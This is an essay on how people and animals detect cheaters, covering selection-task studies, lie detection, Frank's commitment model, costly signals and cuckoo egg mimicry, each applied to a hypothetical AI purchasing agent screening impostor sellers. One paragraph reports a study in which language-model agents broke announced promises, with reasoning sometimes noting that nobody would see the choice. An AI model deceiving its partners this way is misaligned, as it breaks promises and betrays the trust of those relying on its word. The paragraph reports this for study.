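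| Volunteers | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Mothers who might cheat to get their own children into Dover High | 68% |
| Angry volunteers who want to make the supervisor look incompetent | 45% |
| Absent-minded elderly volunteers who might make mistakes | 27% |

A second experiment, with about 350 people, separated three features of the story: whether the volunteers meant to break the rule, whether they would benefit, and whether they could easily do it. In the versions where cheating was difficult, the documents had code numbers, so the volunteers couldn't tell which belonged to which child. When all three features were present, 64% of participants chose correctly. This fell to 46% with two features and 26% with one or none.

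These drops may have a simpler explanation. An absent-minded volunteer could just as easily send a Dover student to the bad school. This doesn't break the stated rule, but a conscientious supervisor would want to know about it and might check all the documents, which counts as a wrong answer. Saboteurs could also make errors in both directions, as could mothers who don't know which documents are their child's. Cosmides and colleagues point out that people easily notice accidental violations of safety rules, which suggests that they don't generally ignore accidents. But nobody minds if a worker wears a gas mask unnecessarily, so a supervisor checking a safety rule only has to look for mistakes in one direction. A breakdown of the wrong answers would help decide between the two explanations, because participants who checked too many documents were still looking for violations.

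### One patient and 21 villagers

If one mechanism handles both contracts and precautions, brain damage should affect both. Stone, Cosmides and colleagues (2002), in *Selective impairment of reasoning about social exchange in a patient*, tested this with R.M., a man who had suffered extensive brain damage in a bicycle accident. It affected several areas that people use to understand each other. The researchers compared him with 37 healthy people and two other patients, on contracts and precautions that were equally difficult for the healthy group:

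| | Social contracts | Precautions |
|---|---|---|
| R.M. | 38.9% | 70.0% |
| Patient R.B. | 83.0% | 85.0% |
| Patient B.G. | 100% | 100% |
| Healthy people, average | 69.8% | 71.0% |

R.M.'s gap of 31 percentage points is unusual. Healthy people averaged a gap of 1.2 points, and about two thirds of them would normally fall within 11.5 points of that average. His family also said he didn't realise when people were taking advantage of him. But there were only 18 contract problems, so about six more correct answers on them would have closed the gap. Stone and colleagues say the case would be much stronger if they could find a patient with the opposite problem.

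R.M. was also worse than the other two patients at recognising social blunders and words about mental states. He may have lost some of his ability to understand what others want and intend, which matters more for reasoning about contracts than about precautions. Brain scans fit this explanation too. *Theory of mind broad and narrow* (Ermer, Guerin and colleagues, 2006) found that reasoning about exchange engages areas involved in understanding other minds, while reasoning about precautions does not. The two kinds of problem seem to depend on partly different processes, but the process impaired in R.M. needn't be specific to detecting cheating.

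Another prediction is that cheater detection should appear in every culture. *Cross-cultural evidence of cognitive adaptations for social exchange among the Shiwiar* (Sugiyama, Tooby and Cosmides, 2002) reports a version of the selection task adapted for 21 Shiwiar people, who live by hunting and gardening in the Ecuadorian Amazon and mostly can't read. Photographs behind little doors replaced the written cards. The Shiwiar participants chose each card that could reveal a cheater 81–86% of the time, compared with 75–92% among Harvard students. The Shiwiar chose the irrelevant cards 29–48% of the time. The pattern held for both original and switched contracts.

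Sugiyama and colleagues attribute the unnecessary choices to the strangeness of being tested. In everyday life, someone who asks a question usually wants to hear anything that might be useful. The researchers had predicted that cultures would differ mainly in the irrelevant cards, which gives their explanation some support. The Shiwiar results make it unlikely that people learn to detect cheaters from schools or shops. But exchange exists in every documented culture, so children everywhere can learn about cheats from experience. Children can already detect cheaters at three or four, which leaves little time for learning but doesn't rule it out.

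### What survives the objections

Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto argued in 1995 that the selection task mainly measures how people understand a rule. Listeners look for whatever makes a statement worth saying. A condition for borrowing a car is worth stating because it forbids taking the car and returning it empty, so listeners think of that combination and it leads them to the right two cards, whereas a rule about Ds and 3s forbids nothing that anyone cares about. Sperber and his colleagues also reported high success rates on some descriptive rules, which involve no bargain, when the story made an exception interesting. Fiddick, Cosmides and Tooby (2000) reply that this theory still relies on an evolved module, though not one specialised for a particular subject.

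The later school experiments were partly a response to this. The contract and its wording stayed the same, but success fell from 64% to 26%, so the meaning of the rule can't be the whole explanation. But the story also affects which information is worth having, as the example of the absent-minded volunteers shows, so a broader version of the relevance theory can still account for much of the evidence.

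Marco Ragni, Ilir Kola and Philip Johnson-Laird compared theories of the selection task in a 2018 meta-analysis of 228 experiments. The results best fitted a general theory in which people start with cards that match the rule, and some then think of counterexamples, especially if the subject or the instructions suggest them. A cheater is an obvious counterexample, so this theory doesn't need a mechanism for detecting cheating. It is less clear why the theory would predict an effect of intention.

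Almost all the evidence also comes from variations on one puzzle, the selection task. R.M. and the Shiwiar were tested with it too, so their results share its weaknesses. *A cheater-detection module?* argues that evolutionary psychologists have been too quick to treat success on any rule containing "must" as a sign of an algorithm for detecting cheating.

It is well established that people are good at finding those who take a benefit without meeting the requirement, even if the terms are unfamiliar and a literal reading of the rule would have them check something else. They do best when they suspect deliberate cheating. Researchers have not settled whether people do this with a mechanism that evolved to detect cheating or with a general ability to understand bargains and motives.

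### A procedure for the purchasing agent

A designer doesn't have to settle that question to copy the procedure, which has four steps:

1. Represent the bargain as a benefit, a requirement and the parties to each.
2. Check only the cases where a violation could show.
3. Separate intent from error.
4. Remember who did it.

Suppose a seller must deliver within five days of taking payment. The purchasing agent should check the sellers it has paid and those that haven't delivered. It can ignore sellers it never paid and goods that have already arrived. The seller would instead look for buyers that have received goods without paying.

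Timing also affects which cases need checking. In some early trials, Cosmides forgot to mention that one party received its benefit first. Participants then tended not to check the person who hadn't paid, and several explained that nobody would hand anything over to someone who came without payment. The purchasing agent can skip this check when it pays on delivery.

For the third step, suppose that honest sellers accidentally miss 5% of deliveries and impostors miss all of them. If a seller is honest with probability 0.9 beforehand, a missed delivery lowers this to 0.045/(0.045 + 0.1), or about 0.31. This is below the threshold of 0.8, so the purchasing agent should stop dealing with the seller. But if the seller refunds the money the next day, as 80% of honest sellers and 1% of impostors would, the probability rises to 0.036/(0.036 + 0.001), or about 0.97. A refund is good evidence here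 because the seller gives up what it would have gained by cheating.

People pay less attention to innocent mistakes than to cheating, but the purchasing agent shouldn't copy this. A company wants its money back whatever the reason for a missed delivery, so the agent should look for every violation and consider intent only when deciding whether to deal with the seller again.

A language-model agent's written reasoning may also reveal its intent. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in games where they announced an action and then chose what to do. Another model read the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises and scored each from 1, for no mention of the announcement, to 5, for strategic thinking such as noting that nobody would see the choice. A low score could mean that the model forgot its promise or only that it didn't write down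 its motive. The purchasing agent also can't normally read the reasoning of a seller's agent, so this check is more useful to the company that runs the seller's agent.

Cosmides and colleagues describe the fourth step as the purpose of the other three, since cheater detection labels a person rather than an event. The record should likewise be tied to the individual seller, just as most models in Chen's experiments stopped giving to a cheater without punishing the rest of its group.

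### Language models on the selection task

Can a language model apply such a procedure? Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave nine open-weight models 80 selection tasks about duties and prohibitions and 80 with arbitrary descriptions. An example of a duty is that a nurse must wear gloves if blood is spilled. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose exactly the right two cards. These are the results without worked examples:

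| Model | Duties | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 70% |
| Qwen3 32B | 99% | 60% |
| Qwen3 14B | 98% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 78% | 39% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 68% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 59% | 29% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 36% | 21% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18% | 13% |

Every model did better on duties, as people do. The three best were all gpt-oss or Qwen3 models, which reason at length before answering. Abe and colleagues mention earlier tests in which older models also did better on social rules, though by a smaller margin than people would. Many mistakes also resembled human ones, because models tended to choose cards that matched words in the rule and to overlook a "not".

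Part of the gap may come from the wording of the descriptions. In one example, the rule is that a spiral has a primary colour on the opposite side, and the cards show a spiral, a triangle, red and green. The prompt doesn't include the fact that every card has a symbol on one side and a colour on the other. The triangle could therefore have a spiral behind it, which would break the rule, so turning it over is reasonable. On the descriptions, gpt-oss-120b always chose the first required card and chose the second 95% of the time. Most of its errors must therefore have come from choosing extra cards, and some of those choices may have been sensible. This ambiguity is less likely with a rule about nurses and gloves.

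The results don't show that models detect cheaters. Abe and colleagues tested rules that were duties rather than bargains, and didn't include a switched contract, which separates looking for cheaters from following the literal rule. The models' training data probably also includes decades of writing about this puzzle. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) describes similar effects of subject matter across several kinds of reasoning and notes that their causes are poorly understood.

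The selection task also leaves out the part that is hardest for the company. The researchers supply the rule and ask for violations, but the purchasing agent has to extract the terms from a contract and notice on its own that something is owed. Once the agent has extracted the terms, an ordinary program can list every paid order without a delivery, and it won't make logical mistakes if the terms are unusual.

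### Gossip about cheaters

A buyer that has dealt with a seller only once can still learn from other buyers' experience. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied whether gossip could make self-interested language-model agents cooperate. In their repeated donation game, a donor can give something up so that another agent gains, and the agents then move on to new partners. Since the recipient can't repay the donor later, a self-interested donor has a reason to help only if others hear about the donation and treat the donor better as a result. The agents write public messages about one another in ordinary language and read them before deciding whether to help.

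*The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), a paper on how agents could learn such behaviour from scratch, summarises this experiment as showing that gossip can sustain cooperation. Zhu and colleagues designed the experiment to avoid two weaknesses in earlier work. One previous experiment included altruistic agents from the start, so some of the cooperation didn't depend on reputation. Another gave agents a central record of everyone's behaviour and a fixed number of rounds. Helping in the last round can't earn any future reward, so a self-interested agent should refuse. It should then refuse in the round before that, and so on back to the first. If agents cooperate anyway, they may be generous, and a company couldn't rely on reputation to restrain selfish ones.

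Public messages also make the problem easier because all agents can read the same accusations. The Reciprocity Gradient describes a 2018 analysis by Hilbe and colleagues in which some of the best-known rules for judging reputations stopped being stable when observers had private, incomplete and sometimes mistaken information. Similarly, the Bayesian Reciprocator lost to selfish agents when observers misperceived too many actions. People still tend to rely on gossip. The same paper describes a 2007 experiment in which participants acted on third-party reports even when these were unreliable.

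False reports weaken the incentive to cooperate, and a simple calculation shows by how much. Suppose helping costs c and being helped is worth b, as before. An agent that helps deserves a good report and one that refuses deserves a bad one, but a share e of reports are wrong. The next potential donor has heard the report with probability q, and helps if it is good. Helping therefore raises an agent's chance of a good report from e to 1 − e, and its chance of receiving help by q(1 − 2e). A self-interested agent should help when

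q(1 − 2e) > c/b.

Without false reports, this is Nowak's condition for reputation. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, cooperation is worthwhile only if fewer than a third of reports are false, even when every donor hears them. If only half of the donors hear the report, the limit falls to one in six.

The purchasing agent faces a similar limit. Suppose another buyer has dealt with all 100 sellers and complains about 80% of the impostors, but also about 20% of the honest sellers, perhaps because a rival paid for the complaints. If the purchasing agent refuses every seller that draws a complaint, it makes 72 − 8 = 64 points, compared with 50 if it accepts everyone. Once about 36% of honest sellers draw false complaints, the agent does no better than if it ignored complaints.

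The purchasing agent could instead wait for complaints from two buyers. If the buyers complain independently and at the same rates, 4% of honest sellers receive two complaints, compared with 64% of impostors. The purchasing agent then makes 86.4 − 14.4 = 72 points on average. But if a single rival runs both buyers, the second complaint adds no information, and the rival can create as many buyers as the purchasing agent requires.

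## Judging a stranger and deciding how closely to inspect

A new seller may have no record, and a rival may have paid for other buyers' reviews of it. The purchasing agent could still question the seller and form its own impression, as people do with strangers. On average, people do little better than chance at this, though many think they are good at it.

### How well people judge strangers

Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006) combined experiments in which 24,483 people tried to distinguish lies from truths without training or equipment. They were right 54% of the time. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, so they leaned towards believing what they were told. They did better with lies they could hear than with lies they could only see. People also looked more deceptive when they badly wanted to be believed, so an honest seller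 that needs the order may look dishonest.

Experience doesn't seem to help people detect lies. In *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?* (2006), Aamodt and Custer reviewed 108 studies and found that police officers, judges and psychologists were no better at it than other people. People who were more confident in their judgments weren't more accurate either. In *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), Maria Hartwig and Charles Bond compared two possible explanations, that people look for the wrong signs and that liars give few signs away. They concluded that the shortage of signs was the main problem. If so, teaching people what to look for can't improve their accuracy much.

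People predict what a partner will do more accurately after they have talked about it. In 1993, Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan told groups of three strangers that they would play a prisoner's dilemma, then let them talk for half an hour. Afterwards, each player predicted what the other two would do, and the predictions were more accurate than chance. *We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) combined three new experiments like this with the three existing ones. In one of the new experiments, predictions were no better than chance. Across all six, the odds that a player predicted cooperation were about 2.2 times as high when the partner went on to cooperate as when the partner defected. At that ratio, players who expected cooperation from 80% of the cooperators would also expect it from about 65% of the defectors.

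This modest ability disappeared when Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, kept the game secret until the conversation was over. Students chatted in threes for ten minutes. Each then decided, separately for each of the other two, whether to keep $3 or transfer it to that person, who would receive double. Their guesses about how the others had treated them were right 109 times out of 206, when chance would have produced about 108. In 87% of cases the guess matched the guesser's own decision about that person, so most students may have assumed that the others would treat them as they had treated the others.

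Photographs contain even less information. According to *Unfakeable Facial Configurations Affect Strategic Choices in Trust Games*, people generally agree about who looks trustworthy, and online lenders favour borrowers who do, even when they can see financial information. Participants in *Memory and metamemory for social interactions* invested more with partners who had trustworthy-looking faces. But in 2022 Bastian Jaeger and colleagues tested whether these impressions are accurate by having students decide whom to trust, or predict who would prove trustworthy, from photographs alone. Neither the decisions nor the predictions had any detectable connection with how the people in the photographs had behaved.

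A conversation about a coming game is much more useful than a photograph, probably mainly because many people cooperate only if they expect their partner to. Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher argue in *Altruists with Green Beards* (2005) that this is why these people's choices are predictable. Two players who get on well may both expect cooperation and cooperate for that reason, so both predictions come true even if neither has read the other's character. A photograph can't create that expectation on both sides. Players who know about the game can also ask each other for promises. Manson and colleagues point out that this turns the task into catching liars, though making a promise may itself change what a player goes on to do.

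The purchasing agent usually has only text. Manson and colleagues describe an experiment by David DeSteno's group in which strangers who talked face to face predicted each other's choices better than strangers who chatted online. A language model might notice things in text that people miss, but the seller's agent may also be a language model, and it can write whatever an honest seller would write. The purchasing agent should expect its impressions to be weak evidence unless it can test for something narrower, as listeners do when they catch a fake accent.

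### When a weak check is worse than none

Suppose the purchasing agent judges the 100 sellers with 54% accuracy, for honest sellers and impostors alike, and refuses those it thinks are impostors. On average, it accepts 48.6 of the 90 honest sellers and 4.6 of the ten impostors, and makes 48.6 − 18.4 = 30.2 points, compared with the 50 it would have made by accepting everyone.

At accuracy a, the score is 90a − 40(1 − a), or 130a − 40, which is more than 50 only if a is above 90/130, about 69%. The unequal rates that Bond and DePaulo found, 61% for truths and 47% for lies, would give a slightly better score of 33.7, because most sellers are honest and people judge honest sellers more accurately than dishonest ones.

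The accuracy at which checking starts to pay depends on the base rate:

| Impostors per 100 sellers | Best score without checking | Score at 54% accuracy | Checking pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 (accept all) | 51.6 | 96% |
| 5 | 75 (accept all) | 42.1 | 83% |
| 10 | 50 (accept all) | 30.2 | 69% |
| 20 | 0 (either) | 6.4 | 50% |
| 30 | 0 (refuse all) | −17.4 | 63% |
| 50 | 0 (refuse all) | −65.0 | 80% |

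If x is the share of impostors, the break-even accuracy for checking is (1 − x)/(1 + 3x) when the alternative is to accept everyone, and 4x/(1 + 3x) when the alternative is to refuse everyone. At 54% accuracy, checking helps only if impostors make up between 18% and 23% of sellers. In that range, accepting everyone and refusing everyone have similar expected results, so even a slight hint is useful, as Coleman's account of trust implies.

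Perhaps the purchasing agent could use a weak impression more sparingly and refuse only the sellers that seem really bad. The odds that a seller is honest start at 9 to 1, and refusing makes sense only if they fall below 4 to 1, so a bad impression has to be more than 2.25 times as common among impostors as among honest sellers. The combined odds ratio in the conversation experiments was 2.19. With that odds ratio, a bad impression is always less than 2.19 times as common among defectors as among cooperators, however strict the judge is. So an agent that judged as well as those players couldn't do better than by accepting everyone in this market. The margin is thin, though, and the true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.6, so a better judge might profit by refusing a few sellers.

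The players in those experiments also expected more cooperation than they got. Sparks and colleagues suggest that this might be sensible if missing a good partner is worse than meeting a bad one. In the purchasing agent's market, meeting a bad partner costs four times as much as missing a good one, but there are nine good partners for each bad one, so leaning towards trust is still right. Warning an AI agent about impostors could lower its score if the warning also makes it suspicious of honest sellers.

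### Why inspection leaves some cheats in business

The purchasing agent could spend time or money to get better evidence than an impression, for example by placing a small test order or checking references. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, Frank (1987) works out what happens to a population when inspection works but takes time or money. He starts from the observation that a blush may give away a lie, but being known as a blusher is a great advantage in situations that require trust. Honest people could then prosper because others can recognise them, even when nobody could punish them for cheating.

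Frank's book *Passions Within Reason* (1988) illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 4 each, and two defectors get 2 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0. A cooperator can give up 1 to inspect potential partners, which reveals with certainty which of them are cooperators, and then deal only with another cooperator.

Let h be the share of cooperators in the population. A cooperator that inspects gets 4 − 1 = 3. One that takes whoever comes along gets 4 with probability h and otherwise nothing, or 4h on average. Inspecting is therefore better when h is below 0.75. The population then moves as follows:

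- **Below 75% cooperators:** Cooperators inspect and get 3. Defectors can deal only with each other and get 2, so the share of cooperators rises.
- **Above 75% cooperators:** Inspection isn't worth its price, so cooperators stop and get 4h. Defectors get 6h + 2(1 − h), which is 4h + 2, so the share of defectors rises.

The population therefore settles at 75% cooperators. At that point cooperators get 3 whether or not they inspect, and defectors get 2 when cooperators inspect and 5 when they don't. If cooperators inspect about two thirds of the time, defectors also average 3, so their share of the population stays the same.

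By the same reasoning, an inspection cost of c gives a cooperator share of 1 − c/4. A cost of 0.4 would leave 10% defectors, and a cost of zero would leave none. Living Economics' *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, a teaching summary of Frank's argument, makes the same point: defectors will be more common where detecting them costs more. If inspection costs 2 or more, cooperators that inspect do no better than defectors, so inspection no longer protects cooperators in the way Frank describes.

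The purchasing agent has similar incentives. If it can inspect a seller perfectly for 0.2 points, inspecting all 100 leaves it with 90 − 20 = 70 points, compared with 50 if it accepts everyone. Each inspection saves 4 points with probability x, so inspecting is worthwhile only while x is above 0.2/4, or 5%. Once impostors are rarer than that, a buyer that considers only its own score should stop inspecting, and fraud becomes attractive again. Part of the problem is that each buyer's inspections also protect other buyers, who contribute nothing towards them. A marketplace that charged every buyer a small fee could keep inspecting when individual buyers would stop, and hold impostors below 5%.

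Buyers can also vary how often they inspect. The economist Georgy Lukyanov models a long relationship in which checking is costly and finds that inspections should taper off as a partner's reputation grows. This saves money on sellers that are probably honest. But an impostor that can work out when the inspections will stop can behave well until then and cheat afterwards. The purchasing agent would do better to keep making occasional random inspections, and to inspect more often when an order is large enough to be worth stealing.

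Even without inspection, the right to refuse limits how common cheats can become. Beraldo and Sugden, in *The emergence of reciprocally beneficial cooperation*, model a prisoner's dilemma that players can decline to play. When cheats multiply, others stay out and the cheats have nobody to exploit. The purchasing agent has the same effect on impostors when it refuses to deal because they are too common, but honest sellers lose their income too.

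### Could a cheat learn to blush?

Frank's model assumes that cooperators show one marker and defectors another. Koliofotis (2021), in *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality*, explains that critics find this hard to accept because the model leaves out defectors with the cooperators' marker. If such defectors can arise, they exploit the cooperators and take over, just as mutants do when they keep a green beard but stop helping.

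Koliofotis defends a version of the idea from Frank's book in which an emotion such as sympathy causes both helpful behaviour and a visible expression. A mutation that removed the sympathy would then remove its expression too. Frank suggests that such emotions first evolved because they helped people resist short-term temptation, and that observers only later learned to read them. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* builds on Frank's work to argue that moral feelings commit people to behaviour that can evolve even if partners never meet again.

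The defence works only if the expression is hard to produce without the emotion. Koliofotis considers whether the brain might produce them separately, and replies that they probably share parts because evolution usually modifies existing mechanisms. This is plausible, but actors can look sympathetic on demand, and the experiments on lie detection suggest that any remaining difference between honest people and liars is small. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* also raises the possibility that selection improves the ability to deceive at least as fast as the ability to detect deception.

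Better-than-chance detection may also be too weak to support Frank's argument. In the experiments Fehr and Fischbacher discuss in *Altruists with Green Beards*, players could predict one another's choices to some extent, but selfish players still earned more than conditional cooperators. If earnings determined how many offspring players had, selfish players would become more common.

A program has no equivalent of the blush, because nothing ties the wording of its messages to its conduct, any more than its labels.

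### How different may a stranger be?

Inspection often shows only how much a stranger differs from what the judge expects. For example, a guard bee at the entrance of a hive compares an arriving bee's smell with that of her own colony, and even nestmates don't match it perfectly. The biologist Hudson Kern Reeve modelled this problem in 1989. In his model, undesirable strangers differ more from the judge's template on average than desirable ones do, but the two ranges overlap. The judge therefore needs an acceptance threshold, the largest difference it will tolerate. Reeve showed that the best threshold depends on how common each kind of stranger is and on the consequences of accepting an undesirable one or rejecting a desirable one.

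Suppose the purchasing agent measures how far each seller's prices, payment terms and paperwork depart from those of sellers it knows to be honest. Honest sellers score 2 on average and impostors score 4. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A score of d is then e^(6 − 2d) times as likely from an honest seller as from an impostor. With ten impostors per hundred, the agent should accept a seller if

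9 × e^(6 − 2d) > 4,

which means d below about 3.4. It then accepts 92% of honest sellers and 28% of impostors, and makes about 72 points. The threshold changes with the circumstances:

| Market | Accept sellers that score below |
|---|---|
| 1 impostor per 100 | 4.6 |
| 10 per 100 | 3.4 |
| 20 per 100 | 3.0 |
| 50 per 100 | 2.3 |
| 10 per 100, but each takes 20 points instead of 4 | 2.6 |

When impostors are very rare, the agent should accept even a seller who looks like an average impostor, because most sellers who look like that are still honest.

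Honeybees seem to adjust in this way. In 2000, Stephen Downs and Francis Ratnieks reported that guards let in more bees from other colonies when nectar was plentiful, a time when bees have less reason to rob each other's hives. This fits Reeve's model better than a fixed standard for who belongs. An agent with a fixed standard would be too strict in a safe market and too lax in a dangerous one, so a designer should let the threshold change with the agent's estimate of the base rate.

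Reeve's rule can exclude honest sellers that are merely unusual. A small foreign firm with odd paperwork may score 4 every time, and every buyer that uses the same template will refuse it. The rule also treats impostors' scores as fixed, although an impostor that learns the template can imitate it more closely.

### Signals that impostors can't afford

A buyer can ask sellers for a costly signal instead of inspecting them. The signal has to be worth its cost to an honest seller but not to an impostor. Suppose an honest seller earns 1 point of profit on an order, while an impostor gains 4 by keeping the payment. For a single order, the signal has to cost the honest seller less than 1 point and the impostor more than 4. An equal fee for both can't do this. A fee of 3 points, for example, would drive out the honest sellers and leave the impostors.

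A fee that is the same for honest sellers and impostors can still separate them if the relationship lasts. An honest seller that expects ten orders from a buyer expects to make 10 points, while an impostor gets only 4 before the buyer drops it. Any one-off fee between 4 and 10 is then worth paying for the honest seller but not for the impostor. This matters for software, because copies of a program usually have the same costs.

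Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that animals' signals are reliable because they are handicaps that only a strong individual can bear. Many biologists were sceptical until Alan Grafen built a mathematical model of the idea in 1990. Collins's *Conspicuous consumption as a handicap* applies the model to humans. In this version, men differ in wealth, which women can't see. Each man spends conspicuously according to his wealth, and women infer his wealth from his spending.

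Such inferences can be correct if the same display costs a better signaller less. Suppose there are signallers of quality 1, 2 and 3. Each gains as many points as the quality that others believe it has, and a display of size s costs it s divided by its true quality. If observers take a display of 0 to mean quality 1, a display of 1.5 to mean quality 2, and a display of 4 to mean quality 3, the signallers end up with these payoffs:

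| True quality | Display of 0 | Display of 1.5 | Display of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **1.00** | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | **1.25** | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.50 | **1.67** |

Each signaller does best with the display that reveals its true quality, so observers are right to believe it. The effort spent on the display is wasted. A signaller of quality 3 would get 3 points if observers could see its quality directly, but it gets 1.67 because it has to spend effort on the display.

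Later work showed that the waste isn't always necessary. Signals stay honest because lying would harm the liar, and Michael Lachmann, Szabolcs Számadó and Carl Bergstrom pointed out in 2001 that honest signallers may lose almost nothing if others punish lies. Signals can also be useful in themselves. In a model by Gintis, Smith and Bowles (2001), individuals share food, help defend the group or punish free-riders partly to show that they would be valuable allies.

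### Communes and taxi drivers

Religious groups often require things that look pointless to outsiders, such as fasting or giving up alcohol. If only committed members find this worthwhile, the requirements should keep out free-riders and help the group survive. Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler tested this in 2003 with historical records of 83 communes in the nineteenth-century United States. Religious communes imposed more than twice as many such requirements as secular ones, and those that demanded more lasted longer.

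Stricter requirements had no such connection with survival among secular communes, however, so cost alone can't explain it. Members may have to believe that a requirement is sacred before they will accept it. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since a commune that lasts for decades has more time to add rules and leaves more records of them. Some requirements may have helped communes survive without revealing anything about members. For example, someone who has handed over all their property will find it hard to leave.

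Diego Gambetta and Heather Hamill's 2005 book *Streetwise* examines a quicker decision, made by taxi drivers in Belfast and New York who had seconds to judge whether a stranger might rob or kill them. Gambetta and Hamill interviewed the drivers and observed them at work. The drivers paid most attention to signs that a robber would struggle to fake. A robber can put on a suit, but can't easily pass for an elderly woman or turn up with small children. When the signs left them unsure, drivers probed further, for example by starting a conversation.

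Honest passengers have most of these signs without trying, so the study supports the condition for a separating signal better than it supports the handicap idea. It shows which signs drivers rely on, but it can't show how accurate their judgments are. A driver who refuses a passenger never finds out whether the passenger was honest, so experience can correct only the mistake of trusting a dishonest one. Most of the passengers whom drivers wrongly suspect are young men from groups that drivers distrust, and these men can do little to show that they are safe.

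### What a program can put at stake

Software can easily supply almost everything that made signals costly in these examples. A costly signal from a software agent therefore has to use up or risk something that copying the program doesn't duplicate.

One possible way to screen strangers is to make them spend computing time. In 1992, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that email senders should have to solve a small mathematical puzzle for each message. Someone who writes to a few people would hardly notice, but a spammer would need far more computing power. In 2004, Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton concluded that a puzzle hard enough to deter spammers would also stop many legitimate senders, partly because spammers can use hijacked computers.

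The purchasing agent's market has the same weakness. With ten expected orders, a puzzle that costs every new seller between 4 and 10 points would separate honest sellers from impostors. If impostors get their computing at half price, the puzzle would have to cost honest sellers between 8 and 10 points. If they get it at a quarter of the price, it would have to cost honest sellers more than 16, and none would take part. Solving the puzzle also produces nothing useful, whether the seller is honest or an impostor.

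A long record is a better thing to risk, because an honest seller builds it through ordinary business. Paul Resnick and colleagues measured the value of a record in an experiment published in 2006. An established eBay seller offered matched lots of vintage postcards, some under its usual name and some under new ones. Buyers paid about 8% more when they could see the record. A seller that ruins its record loses this premium on future sales, so the record is worth more than the proceeds of one theft only if the seller expects at least 13 more sales of the same size. A seller that is about to close loses little by cheating, and one that sells its account to an impostor can profit from the record one last time.

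Records deter cheating only if starting again under a new name is unattractive. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed in 2001 that where new names are free, newcomers have to accept worse treatment until they have proved themselves, because otherwise cheats would return as newcomers. For the purchasing agent, this could mean giving new sellers only small orders. That would also limit honest newcomers, and there may be many of them in a market where companies regularly launch new agents.

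Unlike a record, a deposit works from the first order. The cryptocurrency Ethereum uses deposits on a large scale. The computers that validate its transactions have to lock up money, and the system destroys part of it if one of them signs contradictory statements. This works well because any program can check that the two statements conflict. The purchasing agent's market needs a third party because software can't verify from messages alone that a box of printer paper reached an office. A dishonest buyer could also claim deposits for goods that did arrive.

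Losing a deposit hurts the company that runs the seller's agent, not the program itself. A language-model agent that misunderstands its instructions may fail to deliver however much money is at risk. The deposit still compensates the buyer, but it is better evidence of the company's intentions than of what its agent will do.

Software can also deal with many buyers at once. If a single deposit of 5 points covers all of a seller's open orders, an impostor that gains 4 points per order can accept a thousand orders within a minute, take 4,000 points and forfeit only the 5. The third party that holds the money therefore has to require a separate deposit for each open order, or limit how many orders a seller can take before delivering the earlier ones.

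## Catching impostors who copy the signs of an ally

Deposits and records mean that impostors lose more when they are caught, but someone still has to catch them, and impostors get better at avoiding detection. Biologists have observed an arms race between parasites that pass themselves off as family and the hosts that raise them. When hosts get better at rejecting strangers, only the parasites with the best disguises leave offspring, so the next generation of hosts faces better disguises.

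### Eggs that look right

The common cuckoo lays its eggs in other birds' nests. The female removes one of the host's eggs and leaves one of her own, and the cuckoo chick later pushes everything else out of the nest. Different lines of cuckoo specialise in different hosts, and many lay eggs that closely resemble their host's.

In the 1980s, Nicholas Davies and Michael Brooke put painted model eggs into nests to test whether the hosts' behaviour explains the resemblance between cuckoo and host eggs. Reed warblers were more likely to reject models that looked unlike their own eggs. Dunnocks, which lay plain blue eggs, accepted almost any model, and the cuckoos that use their nests lay spotted eggs that look nothing like the dunnocks' own. Close mimicry seems to evolve only where hosts reject eggs that don't match theirs.

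A warbler that checks may throw out one of its own eggs by mistake. Suppose it has four eggs that look much alike, and that if one is a cuckoo's, the warbler picks the right one seven times out of ten. Let π be the probability that a cuckoo has visited. If the warbler does nothing, it raises four chicks from a clean nest and none from a parasitised one. If it throws out the oddest egg, it raises three chicks from a clean nest, and three from a parasitised one when it picks correctly. Throwing out an egg is better when

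3(1 − π) + 3 × 0.7π > 4(1 − π),

which means π above about 0.32. With real data on reed warblers' mistakes, Davies, Brooke and Alex Kacelnik estimated in 1996 that the threshold lies somewhere between a fifth and two fifths. Few British populations suffer that much parasitism, so a warbler should usually put up with a slightly odd egg unless it has other evidence. In the experiments, warblers that had seen a stuffed cuckoo at the nest were more likely to reject a good imitation.

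Rejection also follows the base rate over longer periods. Rose Thorogood and Davies reported in 2013 that cuckoos had parasitised 24% of reed warbler nests at Wicken Fen in Cambridgeshire in 1985, but only 1% in 2012. Over the same period, the share of warblers that rejected a poor imitation fell from 61% to 11%. The warblers responded to other enemies as strongly as before, so they hadn't become less wary in general.

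Some host birds make forgery harder by differing from one another. Each female fork-tailed drongo in Zambia lays eggs with her own colours and markings. African cuckoos copy the full range of drongo eggs almost perfectly, but a cuckoo egg usually ends up in the nest of a drongo whose own eggs look different. Jess Lund and colleagues swapped eggs between drongo nests and estimated from the results that drongos would reject about 94% of cuckoo eggs. This defence works because many designs exist at once, whereas markers that keep changing can stay ahead of copying for a while. The purchasing agent can use the same idea with sellers it already knows, because an impostor that looks like an honest seller in general may still write, price and invoice differently from the particular seller it claims to be.

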